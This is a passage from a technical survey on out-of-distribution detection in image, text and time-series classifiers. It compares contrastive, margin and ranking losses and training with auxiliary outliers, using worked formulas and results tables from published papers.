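In a separate comparison with shorter training, OPSupCon's reported FPR95 was 22.8 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier methods. This figure excludes LogitNorm, which is in the same table and trains without outliers, scaling the vector of class scores to a fixed length. LogitNorm's average FPR95 was 25.9%, 6.4 points higher than OPSupCon's 19.5%.

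With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the outliers lowered the ten-dataset average from 55.4% to 51.0%, although detection of near outliers from CIFAR-10 got slightly worse. Seifi and colleagues say that OPSupCon maintains or improves accuracy on the known classes, but they publish no accuracy figures.

### Outliers as extra negatives

Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Three Factors to Improve Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add outliers to the SupCon loss in a different way. Only ID images serve as anchors, and the outliers join the negatives:

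ℓᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / (Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ) + Σₒ exp(sᵢₒ/τ)) ]

Here p runs over the anchor's positives, a over all the other ID images and o over the outliers. The outliers have no positives, so this loss does not draw them together either.

Choi and colleagues add this loss to outlier exposure and make two other changes. They use self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the original network supplies target probabilities that the fine-tuned network learns to match. They also train on semi-hard outliers, which the original network classifies fairly confidently but not with the highest confidence.

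They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and averaged FPR95 over six OOD datasets and eight runs. Accuracy is for the known classes, and all figures are percentages:

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 31.3 | 75.7 | 62.8 |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | 93.1 | 18.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| OE + self-distillation | 93.4 | 15.4 | 74.2 | 48.5 |
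| OE + semi-hard outliers | 92.9 | 18.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 |
| OE + contrastive loss | 93.7 | 18.2 | 74.8 | 51.6 |
| OE + all three | 93.4 | 13.8 | 73.1 | 43.2 |

Outlier exposure reduces accuracy, and the contrastive loss restores all of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about half of it on CIFAR-100. The full combination detects outliers best, but its CIFAR-100 accuracy is 2.6 points lower than before fine-tuning.

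The outlier negatives contribute very little to these results. Choi and colleagues also change the number of altered copies of each image in the contrastive loss, from one to eight. With eight copies and no outliers in the contrastive loss, FPR95 was 18.43% on CIFAR-10 and 51.65% on CIFAR-100. Adding the outliers lowered it to 18.16% and 51.62%. The 0.03-point difference on CIFAR-100 is far smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was almost half a point.

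A possible reason, based on the formula, is that tight ID classes weaken the push on outliers in Choi and colleagues' loss but not in OPSupCon's. Suppose a batch contains 50 dogs with a cosine of 0.9 to one another and an outlier with a cosine of 0.3 to each, and τ = 0.1. In Choi and colleagues' loss, with one dog as the anchor, the other 49 dogs contribute 49e⁹ ≈ 397,000 to the sum and the outlier contributes e³ ≈ 20. The outlier's share is about 0.00005, or 0.0025 when added up over all 50 dogs. In OPSupCon, the outlier is the anchor, and the dogs' shares add up to 1.

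Choi and colleagues increased the weight of outlier exposure tenfold when they added self-distillation, so the effects of the two changes need to be separated. On CIFAR-100, the larger weight alone lowered FPR95 from 53.4% to 48.6% but reduced accuracy to 72.2%. Adding self-distillation restored accuracy to 74.2% and left FPR95 almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, self-distillation improved both accuracy and FPR95.

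### Shrinking outliers instead of turning them

Le-Gia and Ahn (2024), in *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave the direction of outliers alone and shorten their embeddings. They start from the observation of Tack and colleagues that SimCLR gives ID images longer embeddings than outliers, and add a penalty on the length of known outliers:

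L = L_SimCLR + α · average of ‖f(x)‖² over altered outliers

Here f(x) is the output of the projection head before normalisation. The score for a test image is the squared length of the average embedding of 32 altered copies of the image.

SimCLR's loss ignores the length of feature vectors, so the network can shorten the outliers' vectors without changing any direction that SimCLR has learned. In practice, though, SimCLR's loss and the loss that shortens the outliers' vectors adjust the same weights, so the second may still change those directions.

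Le-Gia and Ahn also give a theoretical basis for Tack and colleagues' explanation of why ID embeddings are longer. They model the embeddings of an image's altered copies as Gaussian scatter around an average embedding, and prove that the expected cosine between two of these embeddings increases with the length of the average.

Their measurements fit this account. In a network trained on the cats of CIFAR-10, the embeddings of cats and of outliers from CIFAR-100 had similar scatter, but the cats' average embedding was much longer relative to their scatter. However, lengths rose rapidly in the first few epochs and then fell for both groups, though they stayed higher for the cats.

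Le-Gia and Ahn tested the penalty with either one class of a dataset as ID or all classes but one. DIOR consists of aerial photographs and Raabin-WBC of white blood cells under a microscope. For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a vast collection of small pictures from the web. For the other datasets, they came from ImageNet classes outside the usual thousand. The AUROC (%) was:

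| Dataset | One class, SimCLR | One class, with outliers | All but one, SimCLR | All but one, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 |
| DIOR | 72.8 | 91.1 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| Raabin-WBC | 85.9 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 |

The gains are much larger than OPSupCon's, but SimCLR without labels is a weaker starting point than SupCon with prototypes. For aerial photographs and blood cells with several known classes, the outliers brought no improvement. The networks do not predict classes, so these experiments do not measure the effect on ID accuracy.

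### Which outliers to train on

Seifi and colleagues chose Textures because it is small and does not depict particular objects. To test this choice, they trained OPSupCon with Tiny ImageNet instead. Averaged over six OOD datasets, FPR95 was 23.5% without outliers, 21.8% with Tiny ImageNet and 19.5% with Textures.

The six test sets include both auxiliary sets, which favours Textures. Training on Textures lowered FPR95 on that dataset by 12.2 points, while training on Tiny ImageNet lowered FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet by only 2.1. On the four test sets not used for training, the average FPR95 is 21.2% without auxiliary outliers, 19.4% with Tiny ImageNet and 18.9% with Textures, so the choice of auxiliary set makes only half a point of difference there.

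Surprisingly, training on Tiny ImageNet barely helps to detect it, possibly because it contains several breeds of cat and dog. If these images stay in the training set, L_head pushes them away from the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 while SupCon holds the ID animals together.

The auxiliary set mattered more in an experiment by Le-Gia and Ahn, with unlabelled CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. They compared their length penalty with a version of CLIP fine-tuned to separate ID images from auxiliary outliers (AUROC, %):

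| Auxiliary outliers | SimCLR with length penalty | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 62.8 |
| Textures | 90.3 | 60.5 |

With SVHN as the auxiliary set, CLIP only has to learn to tell objects from house numbers. It then groups the CIFAR-100 objects with the CIFAR-10 ones, and detection becomes much worse than with no fine-tuning. SimCLR with the length penalty also has to tell individual CIFAR-10 images apart, which probably keeps it from relying on such a crude difference.

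A caveat to the best result is that the auxiliary set could contain images closely related to the test outliers, because CIFAR-100's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Le-Gia and Ahn say that their auxiliary sets exclude the test classes.

Outliers that differ too much from the ID data become less useful as the network improves. Le-Gia and Ahn trained on two types of white blood cell, tested on a third, and used either two other types or ImageNet photographs as auxiliary outliers. The photographs helped considerably when there were few training images, but their benefit shrank as the number grew, while the other blood cells continued to help. A well-trained network presumably already separates cells from photographs, so using the photographs as outliers adds little.

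A few well-chosen outliers can improve detection. With neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, as ID, a single lymphocyte image used as an outlier raised AUROC from 68.1% to 76.9% on cell types the network had never seen. Ten images raised it to 79.9%, and the full set of lymphocytes to 83.6%.

Choi and colleagues select useful outliers from a large mixed collection. They run the original network on 300,000 random images and rank the images by the highest probability it assigns to any class. For CIFAR-100, they train on the 30,000 images between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Harder outliers generally improved detection but reduced accuracy somewhat, and the very hardest made both worse. They chose the range that gave the best detection results, which would overstate the method's performance if those results came from the test sets.

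### When outliers overlap the known classes

The hardest outliers may cause trouble because some of them are actually ID images. A large collection of web images is likely to include some cats and dogs. If the same kind of cat appears among both the ID images and the outliers, the losses push its embedding in conflicting directions.

An extreme case is a version of Le-Gia and Ahn's method that uses rotated ID images as outliers. Rotation makes a photograph of a car look unusual, but a rotated blood cell looks like any other blood cell. When they trained on monocytes, a type of white blood cell, the penalty shortened both ID and outlier embeddings, training became unstable, and the network learned trivial features. Averaged over the cell types, AUROC was 62.1%, compared with 85.9% for SimCLR alone. On aerial photographs, which also have no upright position, AUROC was 40.4%, worse than chance.

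*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) assumes that the unlabelled pool contains both ID images and outliers. It selects likely members of each group during training and uses the selected outliers in a contrastive loss. About one in five of the images it selects as ID are still outliers, though this is much better than an earlier method.

### Classes with few training images

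Many real datasets are long-tailed, with a few large classes and many small ones. In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

OPSupCon's L_head would treat these classes unequally because it sums over images. At the same cosine, the largest class pushes an outlier 100 times as hard as the smallest. The two push equally hard only when the outlier's cosine to the small class is higher by τ log 100, which is 0.46 for τ = 0.1. For example, if an outlier is at right angles to the large class, the small class pushes as hard only when the outlier is about 63 degrees from it. L_enc avoids this by counting each class once, but it has little weight.

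Outlier exposure has a similar weakness. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) plotted the embeddings of a network trained this way and found that small classes such as horse, ship and truck overlapped heavily with the outliers. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) argues that a uniform class prediction is a poor target for outliers when class sizes are so uneven. It gives outliers their own class and distinguishes those that resemble small classes from those that resemble large ones.

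*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced PASCL. This method uses the contrastive loss mainly to separate outliers from the small classes, which overlap with them most.

Choi and colleagues compared it with several other methods. One of these, balanced energy, adapts energy fine-tuning to account for how often outliers resemble each class. Accuracy and FPR95 on the long-tailed datasets (%) were:

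| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, trained from scratch | 72.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 69.9 |
| PASCL | 77.1 | 33.6 | 43.1 | 67.5 |
| Balanced energy | 76.3 | 30.9 | 40.8 | 61.3 |
| Balanced energy + all three changes | 78.1 | 29.0 | 43.5 | 60.9 |

PASCL improves accuracy more than detection. Balanced energy, which uses no contrastive loss, has a lower FPR95 than PASCL, and adding Choi and colleagues' three changes lowers it only slightly further.

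Udayangani and colleagues report larger gains. They connect each image to the images with the most similar embeddings, including auxiliary outliers, and use a second network to combine information from these neighbours. This lowered FPR95 by 12.6 points on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on long-tailed CIFAR-100 relative to earlier methods. However, their embeddings come from a network pretrained on a separate, large image dataset, so it starts with information that the other networks in the table lack.

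### Testing on a different kind of outlier

*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that training outliers rarely represent everything a detector will meet in use. According to *BootOOD* (2025), this mismatch is especially likely for near outliers, because even a carefully chosen auxiliary set may miss the fine distinctions that matter for the known classes.

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested for this problem directly. They used 158 time-series datasets, including heart recordings and motion-sensor data. Each dataset served as ID in turn. Datasets from the same kind of source provided near outliers, and all others provided far outliers. The network trained only on far outliers when it was tested on near ones, and vice versa.

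Their method, HyperTF, combines a prototype loss for the known classes with a contrastive loss for the outliers:

ℓ = −log [ exp(o · o⁺/τ) / (exp(o · o⁺/τ) + Σₐ exp(o · oₐ/τ) + Σᵢ exp(o · zᵢ/τ)) ]

Here o⁺ is the outlier's other altered copy, a runs over the other outliers, and i runs over ID examples. As in FIRM, outliers repel one another. The loss treats the ID embeddings as fixed, so unlike OPSupCon's L_head, it does not directly push ID embeddings away from outliers.

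The average FPR95 (%) with Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings was as follows. The last column uses MixOE, which makes the auxiliary data more varied by mixing examples:

| Data | Test outliers | No auxiliary outliers | With outliers | With mixed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement at a time | Near | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| One measurement at a time | Far | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
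| Several measurements at a time | Near | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| Several measurements at a time | Far | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

Ordinary auxiliary outliers gave a small improvement in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, training on near outliers made far outliers harder to detect. The near outliers available for training were fewer and less varied, which may explain why mixing helped most in this case.

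The outliers also made the network worse at recognising the known classes. Its F1 score, which measures this, fell from 82.5% to 79.1% for data with one measurement at a time and from 81.7% to 80.7% for data with several.

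## Margin and ranking losses

The contrastive losses described so far, from SupCon to OPSupCon, compare pairs through exponentials of their cosine similarity, so the push on a negative weakens as it moves away from the anchor but never reaches zero. A margin loss stops pushing once a pair is far enough apart. A ranking loss depends only on the order of scores, for example on whether the network gives every dog a higher "dog" score than every cat.

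### The triplet loss

The triplet loss takes an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class:

L = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

Here D is the squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings and α is the margin. The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least α. For unit vectors, D = 2 − 2 cos, so the same loss is

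L = max(0, 2 cos(a, n) − 2 cos(a, p) + α).

Suppose that α = 1, the anchor is a dog, and the positive is another dog at cosine 0.8, a squared distance of 0.4. Three cats could serve as the negative:

| Negative | Cosine to anchor | Squared distance | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | Easy |
| Second cat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Semi-hard |
| Third cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Hard |

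The first cat satisfies the margin because 0.4 − 1.6 + 1 is negative, so this triplet has no effect on training. The second cat is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. Such negatives, with D(a, p) < D(a, n) < D(a, p) + α, are called semi-hard.

Easy negatives waste computation, but if the network trains only on hard ones, it can lower its loss by collapsing, which means giving every image the same embedding. Both distances in the formula would then be zero, so every triplet would have a loss of α, here 1, which is lower than the third cat's loss of 1.2. A semi-hard triplet always has a loss below α, so collapse would raise its loss.

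### The average-precision loss

Average precision measures how consistently a ranked list puts positives ahead of negatives. To train the class "dog", the loss sorts the images in a batch by their dog score and computes a precision for each dog:

prec(i) = (rank of dog i among the dogs) / (rank of dog i among all images)

The loss is 1 minus the average of these precisions. Suppose the list is as follows:

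| Rank | Image | Dog score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 9.0 | 1/1 |
| 2 | Dog | 7.5 | 2/2 |
| 3 | Cat | 6.0 | – |
| 4 | Dog | 5.8 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Cat | 1.0 | – |

The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.917, and the loss is 0.083. Raising the last dog's score from 5.8 to 6.1 would reduce the loss to zero, while raising the first dog's score from 9 to 20 would change nothing. Mistakes near the top of the ranking increase the loss more. If the cat in third place had the highest score instead, the precisions would be 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the loss would be 0.361.

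The full loss sums the results for all classes. Small changes in the scores usually leave their order unchanged, so the loss has no useful gradient. Implementations replace the gradient with an update based on the misordered pairs.

*RankOOD* (2025) ranks the classes for each image instead of the images for each class. For a photograph of a cat, "dog" should score higher than "truck". Its loss, ListMLE, rewards a high probability of the correct order, so it widens the gaps between scores. With a hundred classes, the average score of ID images ranged from about 54 for the top class to −58 for the bottom one. The scores of outliers stayed near zero and did not follow the order expected for the predicted class.

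### A margin loss for text classifiers

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compared SupCon with a margin loss on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large and varied collection of text, to classify documents. The training loss was the cross-entropy loss plus twice a contrastive loss, which was either SupCon or

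L = (1/dM) Σᵢ [ (1/|P|) Σₚ ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖² + (1/|N|) Σₙ max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²) ]

Here M is the number of texts in the batch, d is the number of entries in an embedding, and hᵢ is the unnormalised embedding of text i. P contains the other texts of the same class, and N contains the texts of other classes. The first sum pulls texts of the same class together, and the second pushes texts of different classes apart until their squared distance reaches the margin ξ.

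A fixed margin would be hard to choose without outliers to test it on, so Zhou and colleagues set ξ to the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If that distance is 9, a pair from different classes at a squared distance of 6 adds 3 to its sum, and a pair at 12 adds nothing. If all texts had the same embedding, ξ and the margin loss would both be zero, but cross-entropy rules this out because the classifier could not tell the classes apart.

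They use a margin because SupCon's gradient fades once the positives are sufficiently more similar to the anchor than the negatives. With one positive, one negative and their temperature of 0.3, SupCon pushes the negative away with strength 0.90 when the two cosines differ by 0.3, but only 0.16 when they differ by 0.9 and 0.02 when they differ by 1.5. In the margin loss, the push is proportional to the distance between the anchor and the negative, so it grows until they reach the margin and then disappears. The margin loss therefore has an advantage over SupCon only if the margin is wide enough to matter for outliers.

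Four datasets served as ID in turn. SST2 and IMDB contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, TREC-10 contains questions of six types, and 20 Newsgroups contains posts on 20 topics. The outliers came from datasets for other tasks, including translation and logical inference. Zhou and colleagues tried four scores: the highest class probability, the energy score (based on log Σ exp(class score)), Mahalanobis distance, and the largest cosine similarity to any text in an ID validation set. Averaged over the four ID datasets and five runs, FPR95 (%) was:

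| Training | Class probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.0 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| With SupCon | 46.3 | 43.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| With margin loss | 33.7 | 31.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

SupCon made detection worse with every score, while the margin loss improved it. With Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised average AUROC from 98.5% to 99.5% and lowered average FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%. However, about 80% of the drop in FPR95 came from SST2, where it fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. On 20 Newsgroups, it fell only from 7.3% to 6.0%. Changing the score had a larger effect than adding the margin loss. With cross-entropy alone, replacing class probability with Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 by 27.7 points.

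The margin loss has a lower FPR95 than SupCon mainly because of the form of the loss, not the choice of distance. The margin loss uses Euclidean distance and SupCon uses cosine similarity, but when Zhou and colleagues used cosine distance in the margin loss, FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 3.0%, still much lower than SupCon's 10.5%. Neither loss changed classification accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

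These outliers were easy to detect because they came from different datasets. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues held out one class of a dataset as OOD and trained on the rest. With Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised AUROC from 75.5% to 76.6% on TREC-10 and from 77.2% to 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups, but it worsened FPR95 on TREC-10 from 56.1% to 61.3%. Outliers from the same dataset remained difficult to detect with either kind of training.

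### Unknown requests to dialogue systems

A banking assistant that receives a question about recipes should recognise that it has no suitable response. Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, studied this problem with CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. They trained networks with SupCon first and then with either cross-entropy or the large-margin cosine loss:

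ℓ = −log [ exp(c_y/τ) / (exp(c_y/τ) + Σⱼ exp((cⱼ + m)/τ)) ]

Here c_y is the cosine between the request's embedding and the correct class's weight vector, and j runs over the other classes. The loss subtracts the margin m from c_y, so with m = 0.3, a correct class at cosine 0.8 only ties with a wrong class at 0.5. Because the loss still uses exponentials, it shrinks gradually like SupCon instead of dropping to exactly zero, but it takes a larger gap between the correct and wrong classes to make it small.

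Zeng and colleagues scored requests with Gaussian distributions fitted to the known classes. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of unknown requests that the detector flags with the share of flagged requests that really are unknown. The F1 scores (%) for an LSTM, an older type of text network, and for BERT, a pretrained language model, were:

| Training | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
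| Cross-entropy | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| Large-margin cosine loss | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| SupCon, then cross-entropy | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| SupCon, then large-margin cosine loss | 68.0 | 68.2 |

SupCon added about 2 points, while the margin added only 0.2 to 0.6. SupCon helped more when training data was scarce, raising the LSTM's F1 from 42.2% to 50.1% with a tenth of the data. Part of the gain comes from extra positives, which Zeng and colleagues made by shifting a request's representation in the direction that most increases the classification loss.

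It is unclear why SupCon helped here but not in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The order of training differed, since Zhou and colleagues used SupCon and cross-entropy together. The outliers also differed, since unknown requests to an assistant resemble the known ones, whereas most of Zhou and colleagues' outliers came from other kinds of text.

### Text models since 2021

Both studies assumed that a language model needs fine-tuning before it can detect outliers. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this assumption by computing distances directly from the embeddings of an untuned RoBERTa. They compared it with versions fine-tuned in several ways, including the method of Zhou and colleagues. The FPR95 (%) with Mahalanobis distance is below. The first column averages their results for 20 Newsgroups against seven other datasets, and the second is for news articles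 on topics left out of training:

| Training | Other datasets | New topics, same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.2 | 46.7 |
| SupCon with cross-entropy | 18.5 | 46.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15.5 | – |
| No fine-tuning | 0.2 | 93.9 |

The untuned model detected nearly every text from another dataset, so a contrastive loss could improve little. According to Uppaal and colleagues, pretraining already places different kinds of text in separate clusters. Fine-tuning splits the in-distribution cluster into classes, and unfamiliar texts then land between them. Detection got steadily worse during fine-tuning with every loss they tried, even as classification improved, so they suggest stopping early as a compromise.

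The untuned model was almost useless at detecting new topics within the same dataset. Fine-tuning helped considerably, but the results don't show which loss is better. The published figures for cross-entropy and SupCon are identical on every measure, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks, so they may contain an error.

Larger models seem to follow a similar pattern. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments in which LLaMA models detected outliers without fine-tuning, although fine-tuning on ID data could improve the results. *Trust The Typical* (2026) notes that fine-tuning for a task can damage the geometry that distance-based detection relies on.

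Contrastive training is still used to recognise user requests, where outliers are usually close to the known classes. *One Stone, Four Birds* (2024) trains a question-answering system with SupCon and scores each question by its distance from the centre of the nearest known class. *DROID* (2025) cites later work on unknown requests that combines a triplet-based contrastive loss with an adaptive boundary around the known classes.

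### Weighting each pair by its cosine

A margin loss stops training on a pair of images once the pair satisfies the margin. In *ReweightOOD*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024) replace this cutoff with a gradual weighting based on each pair's cosine similarity. They argue that detection depends on the size of the smallest sphere that encloses each class, because a larger sphere is more likely to contain outliers. The most distant members of a class determine this size, so training should concentrate on them.

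The supplement to *ReweightOOD* gives the loss as

L = log Σₙ exp(wₙsₙ/τ) − log Σₚ exp(wₚsₚ/τ)

where n runs over all pairs from different classes, p runs over all pairs from the same class, and s is a pair's cosine. Each weight w is sigmoid(ms + c), a value between 0 and 1, with separate constants m and c for the two kinds of pair. Pairs from the same class should receive less weight as their cosine rises, and pairs from different classes should receive more.

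Suppose that τ = 0.1 and two pairs of dogs have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3. Without weights, their exponentials are e⁹ = 8,103 and e³ = 20, so 99.8% of the pull goes to the pair that is already close. Now suppose we weight each cosine s by sigmoid(4 − 5s), which is 0.38 for the close pair and 0.92 for the distant one. If we treat these weights as fixed when calculating the gradient, the distant pair receives 57% of the pull. SupCon avoids the imbalance in a different way, by averaging over the positives outside the logarithm.

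Regmi and colleagues report that ReweightOOD's average FPR with CIFAR-100 as ID was 38% lower than SupCon's, apparently a relative reduction. They also trained a ResNet-18 three times with ReweightOOD and three times with a baseline that they list separately from SupCon. The average FPR (%) was:

| OOD dataset | Baseline | ReweightOOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.6 | 16.8 |
| SVHN | 25.1 | 9.0 |
| LSUN | 46.1 | 24.1 |
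| LSUN, resized | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| iSUN | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Textures | 42.3 | 27.4 |
| Places365 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 41.7 |

ReweightOOD improved the average by 16 points over the baseline, considerably more than the averages varied between runs (standard deviations of 5.5 points for the baseline and 2.6 for ReweightOOD). Half of the improvement comes from the handwritten digits in MNIST. As with CIDER, detection got worse on Places365.

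With a DenseNet, the average FPR was 31.4% for ReweightOOD, 39.0% for the baseline and 44.3% for SupCon. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a ResNet-18, the average FPR was 10.0% for ReweightOOD and 12.1% for KNN+.

These CIFAR tests use only far-OOD datasets. Regmi and colleagues tested near-OOD data only in an experiment where they fine-tuned a pretrained network on 100 ImageNet classes. They used two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Their method had an AUROC of 92.3% on SSB-hard, compared with 92.2% for SupCon, and 95.2% on NINCO, compared with 95.5% for SupCon.

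### Four losses under one protocol

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used OpenOOD's datasets and procedures to train a ResNet-18 with four losses: cross-entropy, the triplet loss with α = 1, the average-precision loss and a prototype loss. The prototype loss resembles CIDER's compactness loss but uses squared Euclidean distance and adds a penalty on the distance from an image to its own prototype.

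Genç and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings for each loss by its accuracy on ID validation images. This procedure selected random negatives for the triplet loss on CIFAR-10 and semi-hard negatives on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The near outliers for each CIFAR dataset came from the other one and Tiny ImageNet, and those for ImageNet-200 came from SSB-hard and NINCO. The averages and standard deviations over five runs (%) were:

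| ID dataset | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 ± 0.25 | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 ± 0.18 | 88.85 ± 0.20 | 92.25 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 ± 0.14 | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93 ± 0.20 | 88.80 ± 0.19 | 92.34 ± 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 ± 0.28 | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
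| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 ± 0.30 | 76.95 ± 0.27 | 80.50 ± 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 ± 0.54 | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21 ± 0.46 | 79.32 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 1.15 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 ± 0.22 | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 ± 0.22 | 74.44 ± 0.14 | 84.70 ± 0.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 ± 0.34 | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |
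| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71 ± 0.30 | 82.47 ± 0.20 | 90.54 ± 0.28 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. No other loss beat its AUROC by more than 1.4 points on any test, while the triplet loss trailed it by as much as 9.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the triplet and average-precision losses detected outliers slightly better than cross-entropy. This advantage disappeared with more classes, except that the triplet loss led by 0.04 points on the far outliers of CIFAR-100, much less than the variation between runs.

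Models trained with the triplet loss also classified poorly when there were many classes. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets become harder to form. Batch size may contribute, since they used 128 images per batch on CIFAR-100. If the batches were random, an anchor would share its batch with only 1.3 other images of its class on average, and more than a quarter of anchors would have no positive.

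The comparison tests combinations of loss and score, so it cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training embedding, and average-precision networks used the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread across classes. Genç and colleagues used validation outliers to choose between entropy and the highest class probability for cross-entropy and the prototype loss, but not for the other two losses. For cross-entropy, entropy did better on all three datasets.

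They measured detection only by AUROC, so the results do not show how many outliers each detector would accept at a practical threshold. They also tested only one network architecture and relatively few settings, and they did not include SupCon or CIDER among the losses. The weak results of the triplet loss therefore provide little evidence about contrastive training in general, especially since SupCon compares each anchor with the whole batch instead of one negative at a time.

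### Margins between ID images and outliers

None of these losses requires auxiliary outliers, but a margin can apply directly to pairs of ID images and outliers. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, trained networks with

L = ½(1 − y)D² + ½y max(0, m − D)²

where D is the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, without squaring. For two images of the same class, y is 0 and the loss draws them together. For images of different classes, or an ID image and an outlier, y is 1 and the loss pushes them apart until they are m apart. With m = 10, a dog and a fox 6 apart have a loss of 8, and at a distance of 10 or more they have none. Masana and colleagues leave out pairs of two outliers, as OPSupCon does.

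One experiment used the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7 for training, 0, 3, 4 and 8 as auxiliary outliers, and 1, 5 and 9 for testing. FPR95 was 33.8% with cross-entropy, 21.1% with the margin loss on in-distribution images alone, and 0.2% with the outliers included.

On photographs of traffic signs, the benefit of auxiliary outliers depended on their kind. A network trained with the margin loss on ID images alone accepted 5.2% of unfamiliar signs as ID. Adding other unfamiliar signs as auxiliary outliers lowered this to 4.4%, but adding background patches raised it to 8.7%. Pushing away images that look nothing like a traffic sign evidently did not teach the network to separate one sign from another.

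On other datasets, the margin loss gave much lower classification accuracy than cross-entropy (54.0% against 80.1% on CIFAR-10, and 68.7% against 93.8% on SVHN). Masana and colleagues suggest training a cross-entropy branch alongside the margin loss, much as Zhou and colleagues later did for text. Margins can also apply to quantities other than distance. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) tested an earlier margin loss on the probabilities that a generative model assigns to ID images and outliers, and found it less stable in long training runs than a loss without a margin.

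With cosine similarity, a margin loss for an ID embedding z and an outlier embedding o could read

L = max(0, z · o − c)

where c is the highest acceptable cosine. With c = 0.2, a fox at cosine 0.6 to a dog has a loss of 0.4, and a fox at 0.1 has none. OPSupCon would continue to push the second fox away.

A ranking loss could instead act on the detection score S, such as the largest cosine to a prototype:

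L = average over all pairs (x, o) of max(0, S(o) − S(x) + m)

Here x is an ID image and o an outlier image. With m = 0, only pairs in the wrong order contribute, and these are exactly the pairs that lower AUROC. In the earlier example with six pets and four foxes, three of the 24 pairs are in the wrong order, by 0.05, 0.23 and 0.08, so the loss is 0.36/24 = 0.015. A positive m also penalises pairs in the right order whose scores differ by less than m.

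## Augmentations and synthetic outliers

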